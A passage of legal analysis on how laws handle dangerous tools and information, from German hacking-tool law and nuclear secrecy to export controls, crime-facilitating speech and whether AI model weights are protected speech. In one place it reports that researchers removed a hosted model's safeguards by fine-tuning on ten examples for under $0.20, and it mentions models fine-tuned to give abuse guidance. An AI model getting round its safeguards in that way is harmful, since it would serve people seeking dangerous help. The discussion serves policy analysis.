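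### The German court's narrow reading

Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a computer crime by making, obtaining, selling or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit one. The wording alarmed professional security testers. *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), describes two of the complainants. One managed a firm that broke into clients' networks with their consent, sometimes using malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. The other, a Berlin professor, gave students programs such as nmap, which maps the computers on a network, and knew that a few students had misused them.

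The court refused to take up the complaints, but its reasoning gave the complainants most of what they wanted. A program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing a computer crime and that intention is outwardly visible. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't enough, so the offence doesn't cover dual-use tools like nmap. It does cover malware, but the person handling it must also intend or at least accept that somebody will commit a crime. A tester who obtains malware from a forum to check a consenting client's system has no such intention, even if other visitors to the forum clearly do.

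This reading protects toolmakers better than the government's original explanation did. When it presented the bill, the government wrote that it was enough for crime to be one of a program's purposes. Section 202c also includes an exemption taken from the law on counterfeiting money. Someone who abandons the plan, averts the danger and destroys the tool or hands it to the authorities can avoid punishment, which is close to the defence that Husak favours.

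A general AI model that can find software flaws would probably be a dual-use tool on this reading, however good it is at finding them. A model fine-tuned specifically to break into banks could qualify as malware, provided its maker's aim was evident. But the distinction depends on evidence of that aim, and a maker who calls the model a research tool may be hard to contradict.

Even after the ruling, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from the German computer scientists' society, argue that the ban mainly obstructs well-meaning researchers, since criminals obtain the tools anyway. They would legalise making and distributing the tools and punish using them for a forbidden act. Their evidence comes largely from workshops and interviews, which show that researchers are afraid but not how many stopped working or how many criminals the offence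 deterred. Getting consent for every test is also difficult. A security researcher they cite asked companies for permission to examine their products, and only about 13% gave it unconditionally.

In Germany's best-known recent case, Modern Solution, a programmer discovered that a company's software exposed customer data. The password was stored unencrypted in the software. He was convicted of gaining unauthorised access, a separate offence under section 202a, as heise online's *CCC* reported, so abolishing section 202c would not have helped him. For a researcher who fears prosecution, the access offence may be the bigger danger.

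### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The German justice ministry tried to separate research from crime in a draft bill, BMJ (2024). The bill left section 202c unchanged because the minister believed that exempting ethical hackers from the access offences would also mean they lacked the criminal intent that section 202c requires. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of German hackers, thought this was not enough. Parliament never passed the bill. In early 2026 the ministry told reporters it was reconsidering the question but gave no timetable, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. Petersen and colleagues were still calling for a change that August. The maximum sentence under section 202c had meanwhile doubled from one year to two, as shown by the current wording in Partei des Fortschritts' *Positionspapier* (2024), a small party's paper on the offence.

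Other countries have written explicit exemptions. Petersen and colleagues regard Poland's as the most liberal, because it protects anyone who acts solely to secure a system. Portugal's, adopted in December 2025, requires good faith, no financial motive, no damage and prompt reporting. A paid tester might fail the financial motive condition, even though payment is weak evidence of whether someone is dangerous.

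Britain has moved more cautiously. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who find and responsibly disclose flaws, as Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported. The defence outlined in May 2026 was narrow. According to Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, it would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop on finding a flaw, before confirming that it was real. It would protect only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold. The government reportedly feared that a broader defence would shelter criminals. By July it had still not published the legislation, which was expected to be part of a National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign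 mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

An exemption based on credentials is easy to check but excludes students and hobbyists, who find many security flaws. Poland's exemption based on purpose includes them, but someone has to establish their purpose afterwards, perhaps when police have already seized their computers. Legislators would face the same choice in writing a law against possessing harmful fine-tuned models.

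### Whether computing power can play the part of plutonium

Across these regimes, bans on creation work best where the maker needs a scarce material that inspectors can see. Plutonium fits this description best and computer programs fit it least, with chemicals and germs in between. However, some of the nuclear restraint credited to safeguards had other causes, since few countries wanted nuclear weapons enough to pay for them, and some that might have were under an ally's protection. A possession ban can also work without a scarce material. Many countries punish possession of child sexual abuse images, which are only data, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to hold them. Most AI models have many lawful uses, and a ban on possessing files like these needs either a material that inspectors can monitor or proof of intent.

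Large-scale computing looks like a promising material to control, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%. The paper proposes an international body comparable to the IAEA, supported by chips that can prove what work they have done, so that governments could check a training run without relying on the developer's account.

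Chips are still smuggled, however. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a related, restricted type to train the base model for R1, its widely used reasoning model of January 2025. The smuggled chips would therefore have been enough for a training run of that size, though they would make a small cluster compared with the largest in use today.

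A more basic difference is that a bomb contains its plutonium, while a model doesn't contain the chips that trained it. When training ends, the chips can be used for other work and the weights can be copied anywhere. An inspector could account for every chip in the building and still learn nothing about where the weights are. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Controlling chips can make creating a model slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't reveal where copies of the finished model are.

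Controlling chips does not constrain the cheap acts that follow training, either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that researchers undid the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. It also cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Dana and Colin already own all the computing power they need. An agency modelled on the IAEA might notice Larch's training run, and a rule that sets a computing threshold could give it the authority to intervene. But the agency would be no more likely to find Dana's fine-tune than the police are to find a hacking tool that nobody has used.

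## Laws against publishing or holding dangerous information

Unlike a drum of nerve agent, a bomb design or virus paper can be stolen by copying it, so nothing goes missing. American and European governments have tried to control such information in four ways: making it secret from the moment someone thinks of it, reviewing it before publication, punishing people who teach it to criminals, and punishing people who keep it.

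### Secrecy from birth

In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission from publication. In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, Quist thinks the most important of these papers was probably one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Their programme might have gone quite differently if they had read the American result. This is good evidence that withholding a paper can matter, although it mattered here only because the German scientists made a mistake.

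Congress made such secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the 1954 version, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, or on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most classified information in the United States becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret as soon as it exists. It need not come from a government project, so in principle the law could bar a physicist working alone at home from showing anyone a document she has written.

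Officials have rarely used this power over private inventions. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, found three examples: two laser methods of enriching uranium and, as a former official recalled, some of a company's fusion research in the 1970s. Current federal regulations in the eCFR require the Energy Secretary or the deputy to decide in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. Secrecy has also hurt the side that imposed it. The wartime atomic bomb project told workers only what their jobs required, and Quist reports that this significantly delayed the work at least once.

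The best-known test of the Act came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy didn't make the country safer. In February the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

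In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), federal judge Robert Warren barred a magazine from publishing the disputed passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon more than a quarter of a century after the first American test. The deciding factor seems to have been that a later court could correct a mistaken ruling against the magazine, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

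That comparison accounts for how bad the consequences of each mistake would be, but does little to account for how likely they were. Several things would have to happen before a magazine article led to a nuclear war, including a government deciding to build the bomb and spending years on it. A judge who considers only the worst outcome could suppress a great deal of science.

The government had also kept the secret less well than it believed. In June the magazine's lawyers pointed out that two secret reports describing the same concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library for several years, because someone had declassified them by mistake. Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He ruled that the mistake had not put the contents in the public domain, and kept the injunction. Meanwhile, the dispute was drawing attention to the subject. According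 to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the government classified a letter about the case by physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, and seven newspapers then printed it.

On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur weapons expert, that described the bomb's main components. The government dropped its case the next day. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), a news agency report, cites a Justice Department spokesman who said that Hansen had revealed the three concepts the government was trying to protect. Unnamed officials considered his letter more accurate than Morland's article. Stopping one magazine from publishing no longer served any purpose, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

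The injunction delayed the article by about six months. An appeals court heard arguments a few days before Hansen's letter appeared but never ruled, so whether Congress can make private ideas secret from the moment they are created remains unsettled. The lawsuit also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Several people had published guesses about the hydrogen bomb, and by suing over Morland's, the government signaled to foreign weapons laboratories that his deserved attention.

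### What secrecy buys when others can rediscover the knowledge

The Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States had already tested how much protection secrecy gave the simpler atomic bomb. Its Nth Country Experiment, begun in 1964, was named after the unknown country that would build one next. National Security Archive (2025), a publication of declassified records by a Washington research group, describes how the laboratory asked two young physicists, and later a third, to design a credible weapon using only published sources and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give them hints. They finished a design in about three years. One of them later recalled a senior scientist telling them that it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

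*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) disputes the common claim that the experiment proves bomb secrets are worthless. Wellerstein, a historian, notes that the laboratory's reviewers thought the designers were overconfident about the predicted force of the explosion, and that censors removed most of the remaining evaluation. The remark about Hiroshima is vague and second-hand. Wellerstein also found no sign in the main report that anyone but the designers expected the weapon to work. Records released since then weaken that last point. The project's editor, James Frank, called the experiment a success in a briefing, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But nobody built or tested the weapon, and the detailed evidence is still secret.

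Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But a country could probably find three such people more easily than it could find plutonium. The report estimated that plants to make enough plutonium for several bombs would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million and several hundred staff each year. So keeping the design secret probably did little to hinder a determined government beyond taking up the time of a few good scientists. Secrecy may have been more effective for the hydrogen bomb, because the three designers saw no way to produce a credible design for one without a test explosion. This gives Warren's ruling some support.

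They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, just as Larch's rivals would know that its model was possible. But a rival would still have to pay to train one, much as the Nth country still needed plutonium. Someone who copied the weights would avoid that expense. Secrecy about weights therefore protects the expensive part of the work, unlike secrecy about bomb designs.

### Review before publication

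A government can also wait until a dangerous result exists and then review the paper. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a model for human flu. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but they had all caught it from birds. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had similar results.

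In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing both papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. It changed its mind in March, after the researchers had revised the papers and presented more data. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

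The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from the data. Both groups had read the same manuscripts and met the same authors. If experts can disagree this much about what a paper makes possible, a licensing office with fewer specialists will probably make many mistakes.

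The whole board agreed that funders and institutions should identify risky work early, rather than wait for a finished manuscript. It also wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them. No such system existed, so withholding the details from terrorists would have meant withholding them from many health officials too.

Both papers were out by June 2012. A moratorium on the research lasted until January 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), a presentation by a Dutch biosecurity researcher. In October 2014, the White House shifted its attention from publication to the research itself and suspended new grants for similar experiments on flu and two other viruses. The suspension followed several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories, one involving a flu strain.

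The Dutch government had no power to block Fouchier's paper outright, so it used European export controls, which cover technology that could help someone make weapons. It told Fouchier he needed a licence to send the manuscript to an American journal. Basic research is exempt, and he argued that his was basic, although at other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he at first refused to apply. Facing up to six years in prison, he applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012.

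Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the requirement. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that a district court ruled for the government in 2013. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was basic, or whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific article. American programmers raised a similar question in the 1990s about licences to publish encryption code.

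This left Dutch scientists worse off than a clear defeat might have. Most assumed they still needed a licence, and van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that anyone who disagreed would have to sue before applying, which could delay a paper for years. An article in a purely Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though readers abroad might see it within minutes. It was also unclear whether a scientist needed permission to give a talk or send an email. Fouchier stopped discussing the details of the work while the dispute continued, but he had already announced the main result in Malta. It is not known how many other researchers avoided such work.

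### Instructions intended for criminals

Section 842(p) of the US criminal code, enacted in 1999, covers instructions for making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It prohibits distributing the instructions with the intent that somebody use them for a federal crime of violence, and giving them to a person while knowing that this person intends to use them for such a crime. The section does not require a licence or make any subject secret, and publishing a chemistry textbook does not violate it, even if some reader will almost certainly misuse the book eventually.

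Prosecutors used the intent offence against Sherman Austin, a young anarchist whose website carried instructions for making explosives. He pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a year in prison. A computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon then put the same guide on his own website in protest, and nobody charged him. The law punished Austin for his purpose, but the guide stayed online. The law works better against private exchanges. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, received 30 months in prison after giving bomb-making information to an undercover FBI agent, who could record what Smith said about how it would be used.

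In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher Paladin Press for damages, for helping the killer by publishing a manual on contract killing. James Perry had murdered a woman in Maryland, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in 1993. The boy's father had hired him, hoping to inherit the money from a medical settlement. Perry had ordered the manual, *Hit Man*, from Paladin and followed much of its advice.

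Paladin was so confident of its First Amendment defence that, to get an early ruling, it conceded that it had intended to help criminals. The federal appeals court held that putting deliberate help with murder in a book does not give it First Amendment protection, and let the case go to trial. Paladin settled in 1999, paid the families and withdrew the book. The concession makes *Rice* a weaker precedent than it looks, since few publishers will admit such intent. But the court added that a jury could have inferred the intent from the book and its marketing, which might worry an honest publisher of crime manuals or thrillers.

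After the settlement ended Paladin's sales, the book became easier to get than when readers had to order it by post. In a 2005 law review article, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh reported finding about eight free copies online with simple searches. Some of the people who posted them wanted to oppose censorship and had so little money that a lawsuit didn't frighten them. Shavell's point about people who cannot pay for the harm they cause applies to them. Volokh adds that damages may discourage solvent publishers too much, because they would pay for all the harm a book does but receive only a small part of its benefit to society.

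### Volokh's exceptions and an answer to them

Volokh defines crime-facilitating speech as speech that gives people information that makes crimes or other harms easier to commit. It includes bomb manuals, but also newspaper reports that name a witness, articles on software flaws and realistic detective novels. Most of it has lawful uses, often for the same reason that it is dangerous. A description of how to defeat a lock helps burglars, but it also helps shopkeepers choose better locks.

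Volokh would let the government punish such speech in three situations. The first is when someone gives information to a few people, knowing that they are likely to use it for a crime. This closely matches the knowledge offence in section 842(p). The second is when the speech has almost no lawful use even if anyone can read it, as with a list of passwords. The third is when the harm would be extraordinarily serious, as in a nuclear or biological attack. Volokh is confident only about the first. He worries that the other two will restrict valuable speech and become precedents for broader bans.

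*Hit Man* probably falls outside all three exceptions. It was on general sale, a contract killing does far less harm than a nuclear attack, and Volokh thinks most of its readers were merely curious. Morland's article and the flu papers might fall under the exception for extraordinary harm, though their defenders would dispute how much they would have helped anyone cause such harm.

Volokh rejects the idea, central to *Rice* and to much of section 842(p), that the speaker's intent should determine whether speech is protected. A jury usually has to guess what a publisher wanted, and may guess wrongly about people whose politics it dislikes. An intent rule would also leave a manual available if someone reposted it to protest against censorship, because that person has no criminal intent. Congress could try to close this gap by punishing anyone who publishes knowing that some reader will commit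 a crime, but that would endanger newspapers and textbook publishers. The government can punish someone for urging others to break the law only if the harm is imminent. Volokh does not think this requirement should apply to instructions, because careful criminals plan ahead and instructions are just as useful months before the crime.

The Supreme Court has since given intent more weight. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it as covering only people who deliberately solicit or assist a particular unlawful act. The Court held that speech with that aim has no social value and no protection. This answers Volokh's fear that intent rules will punish useful speech, at least where the speaker has a specific crime in mind. It doesn't help much with a manual sold to strangers, whose author may not care what any of them does. An honest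 teacher can also usually be sure of complying with intent rules, an advantage Volokh may undervalue. Under the exception for extraordinary harm, the teacher has to predict how dangerous a judge will think the subject is.

Volokh also argues that bans achieve little online, because criminals will make the small effort needed to find another copy. That is probably right for a short text that anyone can store and read, but less convincing for a large model, which needs a host with plenty of bandwidth and a user with suitable hardware. Larch's release would still be hard to punish under Volokh's scheme, because it is open to everyone and has many lawful uses. Only the exception for extraordinary harm might apply, assuming that weights count as speech.

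### Punishing the reader

British law goes further than any of these American rules. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online and raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant planned or supported an attack. The wording could cover a street map, so the courts have narrowed it to material that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as instructions for making a bomb.

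The main protection is the defence of reasonable excuse. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2019 the Act has specifically recognised journalism and academic research as possible excuses. But a harmless motive is not always enough. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a mentally ill prisoner who said he had collected information on explosives to annoy prison staff did not have a reasonable excuse, even if his account was true.

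Two cases about *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 manual that shops have sold openly for decades, show how much the outcome of a prosecution can depend on the reader. In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, a student who had fought against Islamic State in Syria and said he had printed parts of the book for a role-playing game. In 2021 Ben John, a student who had also downloaded large amounts of white supremacist material, was convicted of possessing the book. The trial judge suspended his sentence, but the Court of Appeal thought this too lenient and sent him to prison for two years. Section 58 let police act against John before he had attacked anyone, but it did not make the book scarcer.

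Someone with an excuse that would succeed at trial can still be arrested. In 2008 police held Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at Nottingham University, for nearly a week because he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research. The police never charged him and later paid him £20,000. Students who hear about this may choose another subject, an effect that wouldn't appear in court records.

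Since 2015, England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had a similar offence of possessing an item that contains advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, with a maximum sentence of three years. Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extends the offence to guidance on creating abuse images, including artificial ones, and section 76 creates a matching offence in Scotland. Neither section took effect when the Act passed, so it is too early to say what they will prevent.

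The Scottish text lists three defences, which closely follow those elsewhere in the UK. The holder may have had a legitimate reason, may have neither read the item nor had cause to suspect its contents, or may have received it unasked and not kept it for an unreasonable time. The defendant has to prove the defence, whereas a defendant under section 58 only has to raise it with some evidence. A child-protection researcher therefore faces more legal risk than a terrorism researcher. Parliament may have thought this acceptable because so few people have an honest reason to own such a guide. Online services get separate protection if they did not know what a user had stored and remove it promptly once they find out.

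Under the Scottish offence, an "item" is anything in which information of any description is recorded. This plainly covers a text file explaining how to make an image model produce abuse pictures. A language model is harder to classify. If somebody has fine-tuned it to give such advice, a prosecutor could argue that the advice is recorded in the weights, even though no one can read it there. The argument is much weaker for a general model that gives the advice only when a user gets past its safeguards. If it succeeded for such models, many people who had downloaded Larch's model would have to rely on the defence that they did not know what was in it.

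## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

Volokh's exceptions matter only for things the First Amendment covers. A ban on selling poison, for example, doesn't need one. A bomb manual is plainly speech, but a computer program is harder to classify because it can both explain a method to a reader and make a machine carry it out. The US Supreme Court has never decided how the First Amendment applies to software. Several federal appeals courts have ruled on the question, but they disagree, and each binds only the lower courts in its own region.

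### Encryption code and the export rules

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for both. It later exempted the paper but not the code.

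In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), two of three appeals judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and never have to defend a refusal in court. These defects mattered only if source code was expression. Judge Betty Fletcher thought it was, at least in cryptography, because experts had testified that they use source code to state ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also control a computer. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

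Snuffle was an unusually easy case. It couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a missing component, and Bernstein had written it partly to show that the export rules were absurd. Fletcher took no position on object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code before running it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), the court's chief judge withdrew the ruling that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Fletcher's opinion therefore binds no court, even in California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based.

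Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. Export rules let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but he might need a licence to put the same chapter online. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the federal appeals court covering Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. On this view, judges then consider what the code can do when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The court chose intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test, because the government had just amended them.

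### Why a ban on decryption tools survived

Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, lost in court even though the judges accepted that code is speech. Film studios had encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. According to The IT Law Wiki, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian and two others worked out the encryption in September 1999 by studying a licensed player, which led to DeCSS, a program that decrypts the films. Corley posted the program's source code and object code, and eight studios sued him.

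They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. The Act bans breaking the digital lock on a copyrighted work. It separately bans making, importing or supplying tools designed mainly to break such locks, even if the supplier never breaks one.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges accepted that programmers can learn from code, even object code. But they applied intermediate scrutiny because they decided that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricted DeCSS for its capacity to unlock a film when run, regardless of any ideas it might convey. They found that the government had a substantial interest in protecting copyrighted films and that Corley had suggested no way less restrictive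 of speech to prevent instant worldwide copying of DeCSS.

The same reasoning would support a ban on publishing a model because of what it can do. Such a ban might not work, since DeCSS remained easy to find online. The Act also worried researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had defeated the protection on digital music, faced a threat of liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the ban on supplying tools.

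### The New Jersey gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped supplying such files to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead.

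That November New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without being a registered or licensed manufacturer. It also banned distributing to an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make one. Distributing includes lending, displaying and advertising, with or without payment. Either offence is punishable by five to ten years in prison. Since 2020 the company has again offered the files online, but it screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

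The company and a gun-rights group challenged the statute and spent years disputing whether Texas or New Jersey courts should hear the case. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them on every point in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

The plaintiffs challenged the printing ban under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. That claim failed because they never alleged that the law had stopped anyone who tried to print a gun. They challenged the distribution ban mainly as a restriction on speech. A legislature that bans both making a thing and sharing the instructions for it may therefore have to defend the two bans under different parts of the Constitution, and a court could strike down one and uphold the other.

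The challengers also called "may be used" too vague. Judge Cheryl Krause disagreed, because a jury can decide as a matter of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. A similar phrase in an AI law would be more open to this objection, because what a general model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and any further training. Its developer might not know whether it "may be used" to design a pathogen.

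The challengers argued that all code is protected speech. Krause held that code can be speech, but that anyone who claims it is must show that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no First Amendment protection. The judges in *Junger* had compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. Krause replied that some code, unlike a score, has a purely functional use. She added, borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank isn't speech even if it is the best way to teach bank robbery.

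Courts in the region must now consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what purposes the code serves, and what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause never applied this list to a gun file. The challengers named many file types in their complaint, and some of the files were as harmless as a text about gun laws. They didn't explain which files the statute covered or what those files conveyed, and only asserted that every one had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. They also declined the trial judge's offer to let them add details. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether gun files are speech, or how closely a court would review a ban on them if they were. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even presents the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection,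 provided they can show that their code is expressive.

In August the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit contradicted *Junger* by considering what code does before deciding whether it is speech. They point out that judges still treat threats as speech despite their practical effects. They also report that a federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's factors within two weeks.

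The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response on 24 September. By 2 December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court turns down most petitions, and this one also asks it to settle the dispute over Texas and New Jersey.

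### Applying the factors to weights

Suppose a state forbids Larch to publish its weights, and Larch sues in New Jersey.

| Factor | Against protection | For protection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Billions of numbers, set by an automatic process, that nobody can read as text | The judges in *Corley* accepted that even object code can inform a programmer |
| How people use it | Most downloaders run the model or fine-tune it | Some researchers study the numbers themselves |
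| Who communicates with whom | The file instructs a computer | Larch is publishing to other developers |
| Purpose | Producing text and pictures on request | Demonstrating a training method, or letting outsiders check Larch's claims |
| What it communicates | No particular message until someone enters a prompt | A general picture of the world that reflects Larch's choice of training examples |

Larch's side of this argument is probably weaker, though not hopeless. Because Krause focuses on the particular use that the law burdens, a university laboratory that publishes a small model alongside a paper, so that readers can inspect the model, could succeed even if Larch failed. Even then, if a court followed *Corley*, a law aimed at what the model does would face only intermediate scrutiny.

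### Instructions to a machine, or a library in compressed form

Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at Minnesota, makes the clearest case against protection in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights to make a computer produce an answer. A programmer can quickly understand the source code of a toy model, while even an expert can't work out what its weights mean by reading them. This makes weights resemble object code. Rozenshtein answers the objection that weights are a kind of scientific data by arguing that people mainly use them to run a model and rarely to describe anything. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also treat sharing weights as conduct in *Securing the Weights*.

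The comparison with object code is open to question. Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided protecting object code, but Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that source code and object code are both speech when one programmer sends them to another.

Rozenshtein also accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, as they have a right to play video games, but thinks they seldom need the weights because they can use hosted models. Hosted models are little help to a novelist whose subject every provider prohibits. Fletcher rejected a similar argument about alternatives in *Bernstein*, remarking that although Adam Smith managed without graphs, this wouldn't justify making economists get a licence for theirs.

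Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis, a practising lawyer, distinguishes the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode an enormous body of human writing, which its developers select much as an editor chooses articles. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive even when algorithms do much of the compiling. Paradis argues that weights can be protected even though people can't read them, since people can't read the pits on a compact disc either. The argument covers only language models, not others such as models of protein folding.

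The compact disc is a poor comparison because a CD player plays the recording that the musicians chose to make, whereas a language model produces sentences that nobody at Larch selected or has seen. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their sources far more than discs do, but doubts that this matters under existing law.

Even if weights are speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny to rules on releasing them. Music is fully protected, yet in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied a milder test when New York controlled the volume at concerts in Central Park, because the city objected to the noise and not the message. A release rule based on how much computing power went into training seems similar to a volume limit. A rule based on how well a model answers questions about nerve agents is harder to call neutral, because the regulator has to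 read the answers to apply it.

Under Rozenshtein's view, too, the First Amendment would limit what legislators can ban. As Krause recounts, the Supreme Court in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) assumed that data on doctors' prescriptions was a commodity, but still struck down limits on selling it because the state was trying to suppress drug companies' marketing messages. A ban on the weights of models that mock politicians would probably fail for the same reason, even if weights aren't speech.

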